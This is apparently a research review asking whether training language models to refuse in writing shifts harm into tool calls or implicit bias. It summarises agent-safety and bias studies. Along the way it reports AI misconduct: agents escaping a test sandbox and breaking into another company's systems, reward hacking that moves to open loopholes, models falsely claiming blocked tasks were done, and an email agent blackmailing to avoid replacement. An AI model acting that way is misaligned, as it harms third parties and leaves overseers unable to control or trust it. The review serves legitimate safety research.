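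The argument about coverage is persuasive, but it shows only non-transfer, meaning that safeguards may be missing from tool calls. Wang and Huang's model needs the fixed budget to produce displacement, where stricter written refusals make tool calls worse. They justify the budget by correctly noting that all computation is finite, but a budget forces a trade-off only if the AI model is using all of it, and a short refusal uses very little.

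### Competition between responses

Training can produce displacement without any budget of effort, because a model's possible responses compete for probability. Marklund and colleagues describe a common kind of training that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a starting point. Applied to a list of possible responses, it has a simple solution:

new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(λ × reward)

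Here λ is the strength of the training, and the symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose a model with tools can comply with a harmful request in writing, comply through a tool call, or refuse. If the right-hand side of the formula is 6, 2 and 2 for these responses, their probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%. If the developer penalises harmful written answers until their value falls from 6 to 1, the probabilities become 20%, 40% and 40%. Harmful tool calls are now twice as likely, although their own reward has not changed. If the developer also rewards refusals until their value rises to 17, the probabilities become 5%, 10% and 85%, and harmful tool calls are half as likely as at the start.

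A neural network does not follow this formula exactly, because changing one response can alter others in ways that depend on the network. The example also assumes that tools are available during training. If the developer trains the model only in plain chat, tool calls are not among the possible responses, so the probability taken from harmful answers cannot go to them.

When several rewards are combined, a model can also favour whichever is easiest to earn. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studies this problem in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. It attributes the problem to the way the rewards are combined, since the problem can occur even when each reward is sound by itself. This closely resembles what happens with the teachers, but it is caused by the difference in difficulty between the rewards and doesn't require a shortage of time.

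### How behaviour could move or persist

After a restriction, harmful behaviour could appear on an unrestricted channel in several ways, which differ in when its rate would change and in which direction.

| Route | Harmful behaviour on the unrestricted channel | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Training still rewards the outcome | Rises | Gradually, during training |
| The behaviours share internal representations | Rises or falls | During training, along with the restricted behaviour |
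| The refusal depends on a cue that the other channel lacks | Does not change | No change to time |
| An agent looks for another way to finish its task | Rises | Within the task, soon after the block |
| Users take their requests elsewhere | Total rises, but the rate per request need not | As users learn of the restriction |
| A company restricts some products and not others | Unchanged, or rises if features or safety staff move | When the company changes its products or priorities |

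*Training that still rewards the outcome.* The closest direct test is in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026). Its researchers trained a model with a flawed reward that it could get by cheating in three ways. When the cheating rate reached about 40%, they copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards, without telling the model. When they closed two of the loopholes, the cheating moved to the one that was still rewarded. When they rewarded only genuine success, the cheating rate fell to 6% within 20 training steps and later to 3%.

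This displacement fits the economic account well, since the cheating moved while a payoff remained and almost stopped when the payoff disappeared. However, the experiment did not involve refusals, and moving between loopholes in a single reward is a smaller step than moving from written answers to tool calls. Cheating rebounded quickly when the researchers exposed the model to a flawed reward again, so the tendency to cheat seems to have survived under the accurate reward.

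A model's behaviours share weights and internal representations, so training one can change another. This mechanism doesn't require an objective or a payoff. A filter cannot have this effect because it leaves the weights unchanged. Training can spread either harm, as in the insecure-code experiments mentioned earlier, or restraint, as in the experiment by Nawal and colleagues.

A model may have learned to refuse when a request looks like a question in a chat window. When the same request arrives as a task with a list of tools, the cues that trigger the refusal may be absent. Hochberg describes an Anthropic experiment in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then received standard safety training. They behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when they worked as agents. Missing cues can therefore cause a large difference between a model's behaviour in chat and its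 behaviour as an agent, but they would not explain why harmful tool calls became more common than they were before the restriction.

A model working through a long task may try a different approach when one fails, and developers train agents to persist. In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Hochberg recounts that the agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to search for solutions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a shared message board. OpenAI reported that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible.

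The incident resembles the economic case in that the agents turned to other routes when the intended one seemed closed. But OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities, so the incident cannot show how restricting one channel affects another. It does show that models can pursue a task through routes nobody offered them.

*Users who ask elsewhere.* A person who wants a harmful answer can meet all four economic conditions. They have a goal, still benefit from reaching it, may have access to another product, and can decide to try that product after a refusal. People who switch may be more determined than average and word their requests more carefully. In that case, the share of requests that get a harmful answer could rise on the second product even though its model has not changed.

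An AI company is a firm, so the economics applies to it directly. It might restrict the chat product that journalists and regulators examine most closely and leave a tool for paying business customers unchanged. Its safety team also has limited hours, which makes different kinds of safety work substitutes in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense. If outsiders judge the company mainly by its models' written answers, the team has a reason to spend more of those hours on written answers and fewer on tool calls. This would help explain why safety training and testing deal mostly with text, as Gupta and colleagues observe. The fact that chat products came first would also help explain it.

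Hochberg also argues that penalising only the misconduct a developer detects can favour forms that go undetected.

### How far the comparison holds

The best argument for the comparison is that it does not require a model to want anything. Economists often treat firms as if they maximised profit, without claiming that managers solve equations, and judge the assumption by its predictions. Wang and Huang take the same position on AI agents and suggest testing it by varying how much computation an agent has and what each use of it costs, then checking whether its choices are consistent enough for a single objective to explain them. The comparison is also strongest for the systems with the highest stakes, which are agents that developers have trained on outcomes and given many tools. The reward supplies an objective and a payoff, the tools offer other ways to adjust, and the agent can choose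 again at every step.

The best argument against the comparison is that ordinary refusal training removes the reward for meeting the request by other means. A model that learns to imitate refusals has no need to save effort by refusing less often elsewhere. If it refuses in chat but complies when using tools, a missing cue can explain the difference without assuming that the model has an objective. Nawal and colleagues also found that restraint spread after this kind of training, which is the opposite of what the comparison would suggest.

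The comparison seems reasonable for outcome-based training and for agents partway through a task, but poor for a filter or for training on example refusals. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the reward a model receives for completing the forbidden task while it learns to refuse in writing. If the model behaves like a constrained firm, harmful tool calls should increase with that reward and stop increasing when the researchers remove it. If the model fails to refuse only because nothing in a tool call cues the refusal, written training should not change the rate of harmful tool calls at any level of reward.

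## Experiments that compare written refusals with tool calls

Most experiments on this subject send a harmful request to a model that has already learned to refuse, then compare what it writes with what it does. Some researchers score the text and the tool calls from a single run, which shows whether the model acts against its own refusal. Others send the request twice, with and without tools, to see whether a model that refuses in chat also refrains from the harmful action when it has tools. A few studies measure tool calls before and after further safety training, and only these can show whether the training changed them.

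### Refusing and acting in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text and tool calls of each run together. They wrote nine scenarios for each of six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. Seven of the nine contain an improper request, often backed by a false claim of authority or an invented emergency, and the other two contain legitimate requests as controls. The background instructions were neutral, included a reminder to check that an action was authorised, or encouraged tool use. With repetitions and other variations, this gave 17,420 usable runs, all from February 2026.

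A program checked the tool calls against fixed rules. In most fields, any call to a tool that held sensitive data broke the rules, because the simulated tools returned all their data for any query. The program counted the model's final message as a written refusal if it contained refusal wording and none of the personal data that the researchers had planted in the records.

Under neutral instructions, GPT-5.2 both refused in writing and made a forbidden call in 21% of the improper scenarios, and the other five models did so in 2% to 8%. These figures are low partly because the models often did not refuse at all. Forbidden calls were much more common among runs that contained a written refusal. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34% to 53% for the other four models. The reminder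 about authorisation lowered the range to 1% to 31%, but about 4,500 runs still included 219 such cases, almost half of them in the legal scenarios.

Some of these cases are less contradictory than they look, because the program scored only the final message, which comes after the tool calls. A model could have opened a file, seen what was in it and then declined to pass it on. Declining at that point is better than handing over the data, but in a real company the query would already have reached the database.

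Nawal and colleagues found the same combination in a setting where this explanation is less plausible. They gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a real web page on the topic and a tool to fetch it. In 33.6% of the cases where a model fetched the page, the same turn contained a written refusal. The share ranged from 0% in Mistral-7B to 47% in Mistral-Nemo-12B. Turns with a tool call but no text counted as having no refusal, so the share among turns with text would be higher. However, fetching a public page does little damage by itself, and a model might have a legitimate reason to look at one before deciding what to do.

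### Models that rarely use tools

A model can avoid forbidden calls by recognising that a request is harmful, or by seldom calling tools. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made far fewer forbidden calls than the other models, but under neutral instructions it made no tool calls at all in 74% of the improper scenarios.

| Model | Forbidden call, neutral instructions | Forbidden call, with safety reminder | No tool call at all, neutral | No tool call at all, with reminder |
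|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 74% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 22% | 67% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 21% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 19% | 58% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 14% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 7% | 23% |

When Cartagena and Teixeira looked only at runs with at least one tool call, the differences between models shrank. Under neutral instructions, 24% of Claude's runs with a tool call contained nothing forbidden, compared with 11% to 15% for the other models. They conclude that Claude does better mainly because it avoids tools. That conclusion may be too harsh, since declining to call a tool is often the right response to an improper request. If a model does call a tool in these scenarios, the call will usually be forbidden, because the user asked for forbidden data.

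The reminder also worked mainly by reducing tool use. It told models to explain why they could not comply instead of proceeding with tool calls. This restricted both channels at once, so the result cannot show whether restraint in one channel affects the other. Still, a few sentences of instruction changed tool calls a great deal, which is evidence against any theory that safety instructions affect only a model's prose.

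To tell whether a model is cautious about harmful requests or reluctant to use tools at all, a researcher needs to know how often it uses tools on harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues found that Command-R-7B did so 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. On harmful requests, every tool call it made was unsafe, but it called tools on only 11% of them, so it still looked like the safest of the five models by its rate of unsafe calls. In smaller follow-up samples, between 89% and 96% of its calls were unsafe. Much of its apparent safety therefore comes from using tools less, and a customer who changed its instructions to make it more active might lose that protection.

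### Blocking the tools instead

In a third of their runs, Cartagena and Teixeira restricted the tools rather than the text. Software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as without the block, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 percentage points. Under neutral instructions, the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data in writing fell by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model, probably because the models had less personal data to repeat.

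Restricting tools therefore did not shift this kind of harm into written answers. The effect on tool calls themselves is less clear. Cartagena and Teixeira noticed that some models stopped after a denial while others kept trying with different tools, and a few told the user they had completed a task that the software had blocked. They describe these observations as preliminary and give no rates.

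### The same request with and without tools

The largest set of matched requests comes from Gupta and colleagues, who wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. The prompts come in groups of three with the same intent. One version is for plain chat, another gives the model tools, and the third gives it tools and adds the kind of pressure people use to get around safeguards. Each model therefore received 384 harmful groups.

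The four fields had five tools each, including one for wire transfers and one for changing a student's grade. Each of the 20 tools had one rule that defined a forbidden action. A call broke a rule if, for example, it asked for protected health information or gave "skip_approval" as the approval number. The rules wrongly flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests, too few to explain the main results.

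The conditioned divergence introduced earlier is then a simple fraction:

conditioned divergence = U / R

Conditioned divergence is U/R, where R is the number of harmful requests that a model refused in chat and U is the number of those that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat and made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence is 51.9%. The calculation excludes requests that the model answered in chat, so a model doesn't score badly merely because it seldom refuses.

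| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Unsafe call, requests it refused in chat (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe call, requests it did not refuse in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

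The figures are for ordinary prompts with tools, and the last column is calculated from the others. In every model, unsafe calls were less common for requests the model had refused in chat than for those it had answered, which is some evidence that text refusals and actions are related. The difference is large for Llama-3.1-70B and small for Qwen3-14B and Command-R-7B. Restraint in chat and with tools might share a cause inside the model, or some requests might be so blatant that a model refuses them in either setting.

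Adding pressure changed the models' behaviour less than giving them tools did. It raised conditioned divergence from 52% to 66% in Qwen3-14B and from 29% to 35% in Mistral-7B, but did not raise it in the other three models. A safety reminder in the instructions lowered the rate in all five, with the largest improvement in Gemma-3-27B, from 25% to 3%. With the reminder, Qwen3-14B still made unsafe calls on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

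The chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool prompts often name the tool to use. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap could therefore come from the wording. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by keeping the prompts identical. Two models acted as banking assistants that were not allowed to transfer more than 1,000 dollars at a time or split a payment to get around the limit. In chat, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules. With tools, it made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. In one example, a model that had refused in chat to transfer 2,000 dollars sent two payments of 1,000 dollars when given the tool.

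This comparison also has a weakness, because giving bad advice and attempting a payment are different offences, and a model without a transfer tool cannot attempt a payment. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but in the chat results Mistral 7B gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of cases.

### What the presence of a tool changes

Connecting a model to tools adds a list of the tools to its input, along with an instruction to use them and, usually, a description of the model as an agent. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, introduced these changes one at a time. They tested eight open models on harmful requests from AgentHarm, a standard collection of tasks for agents.

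| Model | Refusals in plain chat | Described as an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

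Describing the model as an agent had no consistent effect. Showing it the tools reduced refusals in all eight models, even though the prompt asked for an answer in ordinary prose, and accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall. The instruction to use the tools accounted for the rest. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both refused about 94% of the requests in chat, but with tools their refusal rates were 68 percentage points apart.

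A language model judged the chat answers, whereas a program checked for specific tool calls, so the difference in scoring method could explain part of the gap. Rodríguez and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could, and models that reason before acting might behave differently.

A list of tools can greatly affect how often a model refuses, even when nobody has asked it to use them. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this effect to the rigid format in which developers normally write the list, with brackets, labelled fields and data types. On a different set of requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% in chat and 3% as an agent. The researchers then looked inside the model to see which part of the agent's input caused the drop.

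### The refusal signal inside the model

As a language model reads a request, each layer of the network turns it into a long list of numbers, known as *activations*. Earlier research found that one direction in this space of numbers often tracks whether a model will refuse. To find it, Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful chat requests, averaged them for harmless ones, and took the difference:

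r = (average for harmful − average for harmless), scaled to length 1

refusal signal = x · r

Here x is the model's activations just before it replies to a new request, and the dot product measures how far they point in the direction r. A request with a high refusal signal resembles the harmful chat requests.

When tools were present, the average signal for harmful requests fell in all of the five models except Llama-3.1-70B. In all five, a weak signal also predicted unsafe calls. When a request that led to an unsafe call was compared with one that did not, both chosen at random, the unsafe one had the lower signal between 76% and 86% of the time.

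A prediction like this does not establish a cause, so Gupta and colleagues tested for one directly. While a model handled a request with tools, they reset the signal to the value it had for the matching chat request. If the weakened signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should have prevented them.

| Model | Unsafe calls that the reset prevented | Of these, replaced by a safe call | Of these, replaced by no call |
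|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3 points | 87 points |
| Command-R-7B | 34% | 6 points | 29 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9 points | 15 points |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6 points | 13 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3 points | 9 points |

In four of the models, most of the unsafe calls still happened. Where the reset worked, it more often stopped the model from calling any tool than led it to make a safe call. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The results for Gemma-3-27B and Command-R-7B are less certain, because each is based on about 40 unsafe calls.

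Strengthening the signal further had a similar effect. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, a setting strong enough to remove almost all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of calls on harmless requests. Milder settings did better. One reduced unsafe calls in Mistral-7B from 27% to 17% without affecting harmless use. Overall, though, the signal seems to influence whether a model acts more than how carefully it acts.

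The "refusal signal" may be misnamed. When Gupta and colleagues deleted this direction from the network, refusals in chat fell in three models but rose in Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B, where they should also have fallen if the direction produced refusals. Rodríguez and colleagues calculated essentially the same contrast and interpreted it as a signal of harm. Adding tools shifted the activations along this direction, but no more than along directions chosen at random. A fall in the average signal may therefore be a side effect of changing the prompt.

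On this account, a model with tools still detects that a request is harmful but needs a stronger harm reading before it refuses. Most models refused even requests with low harm readings in chat, but with tools they started refusing only at much higher readings. For the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. The gap was smaller for the third with the highest readings.

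Pan and colleagues put more weight on a loss of information. They measured how well the chat-derived signal separated harmful from harmless requests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.93 in chat and 0.74 when the model was given a list of tools. Rodríguez and colleagues report similar figures for the same model, 0.95 and 0.81, but emphasise how much of the information remains.

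When Pan and colleagues then rewrote the list of tools in plain text while keeping its meaning, the score for Llama-3.1-8B recovered to 0.89. It stayed low, at 0.78, when they kept the rigid format but replaced the meaningful words with invented ones. The format therefore lowered the score more than the knowledge of what the tools could do. Two other models showed the same pattern, although in Qwen3-8B the plain text recovered only about half of the loss. The researchers suggest that training in tool use repeatedly pairs this format with taking action, so the format becomes a cue to act.

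This finding also led to a safeguard in which the model first judges the request using the plain-text list, and receives the properly formatted tools only if it considers the request safe. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 24% to 71%. A similar check that kept the usual format did less well, so the extra step alone does not explain the gain.

If Pan and colleagues are right, much of the gap between chat and tool use comes from a cue in the input. That would fit the missing-cue explanation better than the comparison with a firm.

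### Tool calls before and after training

All of these models had learned to refuse before anyone tested them with tools. Non-transfer is the simplest reading of the gaps, but without an earlier measurement, the gaps do not rule out the other two outcomes. Rodríguez and colleagues say their experiments cannot show at which stage of training the gap arose.

Safety training may have affected tool calls at first, and later training to make the model helpful may have removed the effect. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives some evidence against this. In that study, models trained to be safe in agent tasks and then trained to be helpful kept 84% of their safety gains. But their safety training used agent tasks from the start, and restraint learned only in chat might be easier to lose.

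Researchers have added more safety training to finished models and measured the effect. The base model, which has not learned to refuse anything, would be the natural baseline, but it does not reliably follow instructions or format tool calls correctly, so it might make few harmful calls only because it is unable to make them.

In a pilot, Nawal and colleagues trained each of seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. They then counted how often each model fetched a web page in response to a separate set of harmful requests. In three models, restraint spread from text to tool use.

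| Model | Fetched the page for harmful requests, before | The same, after | Fetched the page for harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

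Restraint spread in the models in the first three rows, but they still fetched the page for 28% to 51% of the harmful requests. The result for Llama-3.2-3B is more ambiguous because the model also lost some of its normal tool use.

Nawal and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-7B as a failed training run, along with the two models that stopped using the tool altogether. After training in written refusal, Qwen2.5-7B's harmful calls rose from 70% to 99%, which on its own would look like displacement. But the model had also begun to produce tool-call markers repeatedly, and it called the tool for every harmless request too. Treating these runs as failures seems right, although the method was clearly fragile, since it failed on three of seven models. The same training on a different random ordering of the examples might have given different results.

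A larger, more recent test had a similar result. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen 3.6-27B write its own training material from a document describing how it should behave. The material consisted of 14,274 written dilemmas in matched pairs. The dilemmas in each pair differed by one fact that changed the right response, such as whether someone had given permission. The model answered each dilemma in a single message, without tools, and learned from the answers it judged best.

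The researchers then tested the model as an agent. On AgentHarm, its score for how far it carried out harmful tasks fell from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100. Its score on harmless tasks that needed the same tools stayed at about 77, so it had not become less capable or less willing to act. In another test, the model runs a company's email and learns that it is about to be replaced. Its average rate of blackmail and other serious misconduct fell from 79% to 4%.

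These results contrast with the Anthropic experiment that Hochberg describes, in which standard safety training fixed a model's behaviour in chat but not in its work as an agent. Unlike the models in Zhang and colleagues' study, Anthropic's had first learned to cheat. The content of the training may also matter. Zhang and colleagues trained on text alone, but many situations in that text depend on what an assistant is authorised to do, and an agent has to make similar judgements. A model that learns only to apologise when a question sounds dangerous gets much less practice at them. The study is therefore good evidence that training on one output can improve behaviour on another, but weaker evidence that training in written refusals does so.

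Zhang and colleagues also report a version of their method that scored worse on tool use. The full method rewarded the model both for following the general document and for meeting detailed criteria written for each dilemma. When they rewarded the model only for following the document, the AgentHarm score rose from 22.6 to 26.7, while the share of responses that pursued power or self-preservation in a separate test fell from 57% to 43%. These results don't establish displacement, because the two tests measure different behaviours and a rise of four points on 176 tasks may be noise. They do suggest that the effect of text training on tool calls can depend on what the training rewards.

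## Experiments that reduce one kind of bias and measure others

A language model can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still follow the same stereotype in another task. *Explicit bias* is agreement with a stereotype that the question states openly, such as that black is more related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". *Implicit bias* appears in indirect tasks, such as when a researcher gives the model the words "revolver" and "wallet" and asks it to write "black" next to one and "white" next to the other. Psychologists first drew this distinction for people, who often deny a prejudice in a questionnaire but pair words faster when the pairs match the stereotype.

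Several of these studies measured the same model before and after a restriction, on both the targeted bias and others. Few studies of tool calls have done this, so these studies are the closest thing to a direct test of displacement. Their main limitation is that questionnaire answers and word pairings are both written output, so any shift is between two tasks on the same channel. The studies can show whether training against one behaviour tends to increase a related one, but they give only indirect evidence about tool calls such as payments or database queries.

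### Less explicit bias, more implicit bias

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. They wrote 9,232 prompts in which the explicit and implicit versions nearly matched in content, length and word order. Each prompt linked "black" and "white" to a bad word and a good one, such as a weapon and a harmless object, "guilty" and "innocent", or "horrible" and "lovely".

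An unbiased model would reject the explicit statements and score about 0%. In the implicit task it has to pair the words, so it would choose at random and score about 50%.

| Llama 3 70B | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Taken at face value, this is displacement, since the targeted behaviour fell by 41 percentage points and a related one rose by 27. Unlike the gaps between chat and tool use, these changes are measured against a baseline.

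However, alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, which could raise the implicit score by itself. Suppose a base model does the task properly on only 35% of the prompts and guesses on the rest, and that it makes the stereotyped pairing 90% of the time when it does the task properly. Its score would be 0.35 × 90% + 0.65 × 50%, or 64%. If training then taught it to do the task properly every time and changed nothing else, the score would rise to 90%. These numbers are invented to match the results, and nobody has shown that this happened, but comparing a base model with an aligned one can't rule it out.

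There is some evidence that post-training has broad effects of this kind. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) looked at cues that can sway a model's answer, such as a suggestion from the user. Most base models almost never followed these cues, while the aligned versions did. The difference also appeared with cues other than explicit suggestions, and post-training may have changed how the models use context in general.

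### When "black" is only a colour

Sun and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation for the rise, which is that the aligned model read "black" and "white" as colours unless something in the prompt pointed to race. When the prompts replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, less often than a random choice would. When the prompts said to treat black and white purely as colours, it made the pairing 93.6% of the time, almost the same as with no such instruction.

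To test this, the researchers looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They ran the word-pairing prompts, copied the activations for "black" and "white", and inserted them into a different prompt, which asked whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour. They then calculated:

colour score = change in the probability of "color" − change in the probability of "race"

A positive score means that the copied activations pushed the model towards colour, and a negative score means that they pushed it towards race.

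| Words in the pairing task | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| The same words, described as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The base model treated race and colour as about equally likely meanings throughout. The aligned model strongly favoured race for names and colour for the ambiguous words. On this account, the aligned model has learned restraint about race but does not apply it when it has not represented the words as racial.

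This resembles the missing-cue explanation for unsafe tool calls, but it can also explain an increase. Here the training itself seems to have weakened the cue by making the model less likely to connect an ambiguous word with race. That can happen without any objective or payoff, so even if the rise is real displacement, it doesn't make the model much like a firm.

If the model is biased because it reads "black" and "white" as colours, making it read them as racial should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them while the aligned 8B model did the pairing task. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. In a second experiment, they trained the model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of the two words as racial, and implicit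 bias fell to 42.4%.

Explicit bias fell as well, from 61.1% to 11.5% in the version that changed only the early layers. The two kinds of bias therefore behaved more like complements than substitutes. If they were substitutes, as two tasks can be for an employee with limited hours, reducing one should have increased the other.

The 61.1% figure is also a problem for the explanation, because it means that the aligned 8B model still agreed with most of the explicit statements, whereas the aligned 70B model had nearly stopped agreeing with them. The interventions were therefore carried out on a model that was heavily biased on both tests. They show that awareness of race can reduce implicit bias, but not that losing this awareness caused the rise in implicit bias in the 70B model. The training also made the model fail to give a clear answer more often. The failure rate rose from 0.7% to about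 17% when the training changed the late layers or all of them, and to 3.7% when it changed the early layers.

How much the rise matters depends on what the pairing test measures. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, which is a reasonable standard for text that people will read. But if the model is treating the words as colours, its pairing of "black" with "revolver" is weaker evidence about how it would treat a black job applicant. An employer's software is more likely to give the model an applicant's name than the word "black", and the aligned model did not favour the stereotype when tested with names.

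### A second experiment found no rise

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did their own alignment training on the base versions of two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, using a public Anthropic dataset of people's preferences for harmless answers. They measured explicit and implicit bias every 100 training steps. Explicit bias fell to nearly zero, but the reduction did not transfer to implicit bias, which stayed within a stable range.

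The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues averaged their results across six stereotypes about gender, race, age and disability, which could hide a rise in one of them. They used far smaller models than Llama 3 70B and added only one kind of training, whereas Sun and colleagues compared models before and after all of Meta's post-training, which included training to follow instructions.

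The most important difference may be the choice of words. For race, Zhao and colleagues used typically white and black names, which are much harder to mistake for colours. The model received ten names, five from each group, and chose two to fill the blanks in a sentence such as "___ relates to good as ___ relates to bad". An answer counted as stereotyped only if both blanks matched the stereotype. A model that chose two names at random would give a stereotyped answer 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9), and one that always chose a name from each group but placed them in the blanks at random would do so 50% of the time.

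Zhao and colleagues also tested six large aligned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' implicit scores for race were between 27% and 46%, which is within the range that a model with no racial preference could produce. For gender and occupation, the scores were between 73% and 100%. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, because neither found strong racial stereotyping in large aligned models when the test used names. The rise that Sun and colleagues found is specific to two ambiguous words.

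Zhao and colleagues have the better design for testing whether a restriction causes a rise elsewhere, because their only change was training on harmlessness. However, their models were small, and an effect that depends on how a large model interprets an ambiguous word might not appear in a model with 1 billion parameters.

Zhao and colleagues also compared base models of different sizes, all without alignment training. The larger models, with more training data, had less explicit bias and more implicit bias. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, scored 0.03 on the explicit test and about 0.72 on the implicit one. A large gap between the two scores can therefore appear without alignment training, so finding one in a finished model is poor evidence that alignment training shifted bias from explicit to implicit.

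In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on seven tasks. Models that declined to choose between castes for a leadership role still filled a blank about a "pure and sacred" person with "Brahmin", the name of a high caste. The researchers conclude that safety training redirected the bias, but they did not test any model before that training, so the results don't show whether the training caused this pattern.

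Some of Kumar and colleagues' own figures also suggest the opposite. When asked to choose between two groups for a position, GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the time and gave the stereotyped answer every time it did choose. When it completed sentences, it refused only 1.6% of the time, but just 57% of its answers were stereotyped. Counting refusals as unbiased, it stereotyped in about 77% of the choices and 56% of the sentence completions. Their evidence that refusals are uneven is more convincing. In fill-in-the-blank prompts about race, the models refused 13.6% of the negative descriptions but only 3.4% of the positive ones. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. The models seem to have learned to avoid insulting a disadvantaged group but not to avoid flattering a privileged one, which could happen even if restricting the insults did not increase the flattery.

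### Prejudice about dialect

In the best-known example of this pattern, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked models to describe the people who wrote a set of tweets, without mentioning race. Some of the tweets were in African American English and others in standard American English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning. The models linked the African American English versions with words such as "lazy" and "stupid". In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was not.

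The researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They rated the adjectives that each model chose on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Average rating of the adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When the prompt mentioned African Americans openly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| When only the dialect differed | −1.15 | −1.03 |

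Human feedback made the open stereotypes much more favourable but did not significantly change the hidden ones. Hofmann and colleagues correctly report that it widened the gap between the two. But the gap widened because the open stereotypes improved, so this too is a case where bias did not shift from one output to another. A separate measure of the hidden stereotypes' strength rose from 0.153 to 0.187, but this difference could easily be due to chance. With only nine prompts per model, the experiment could have missed a modest increase.

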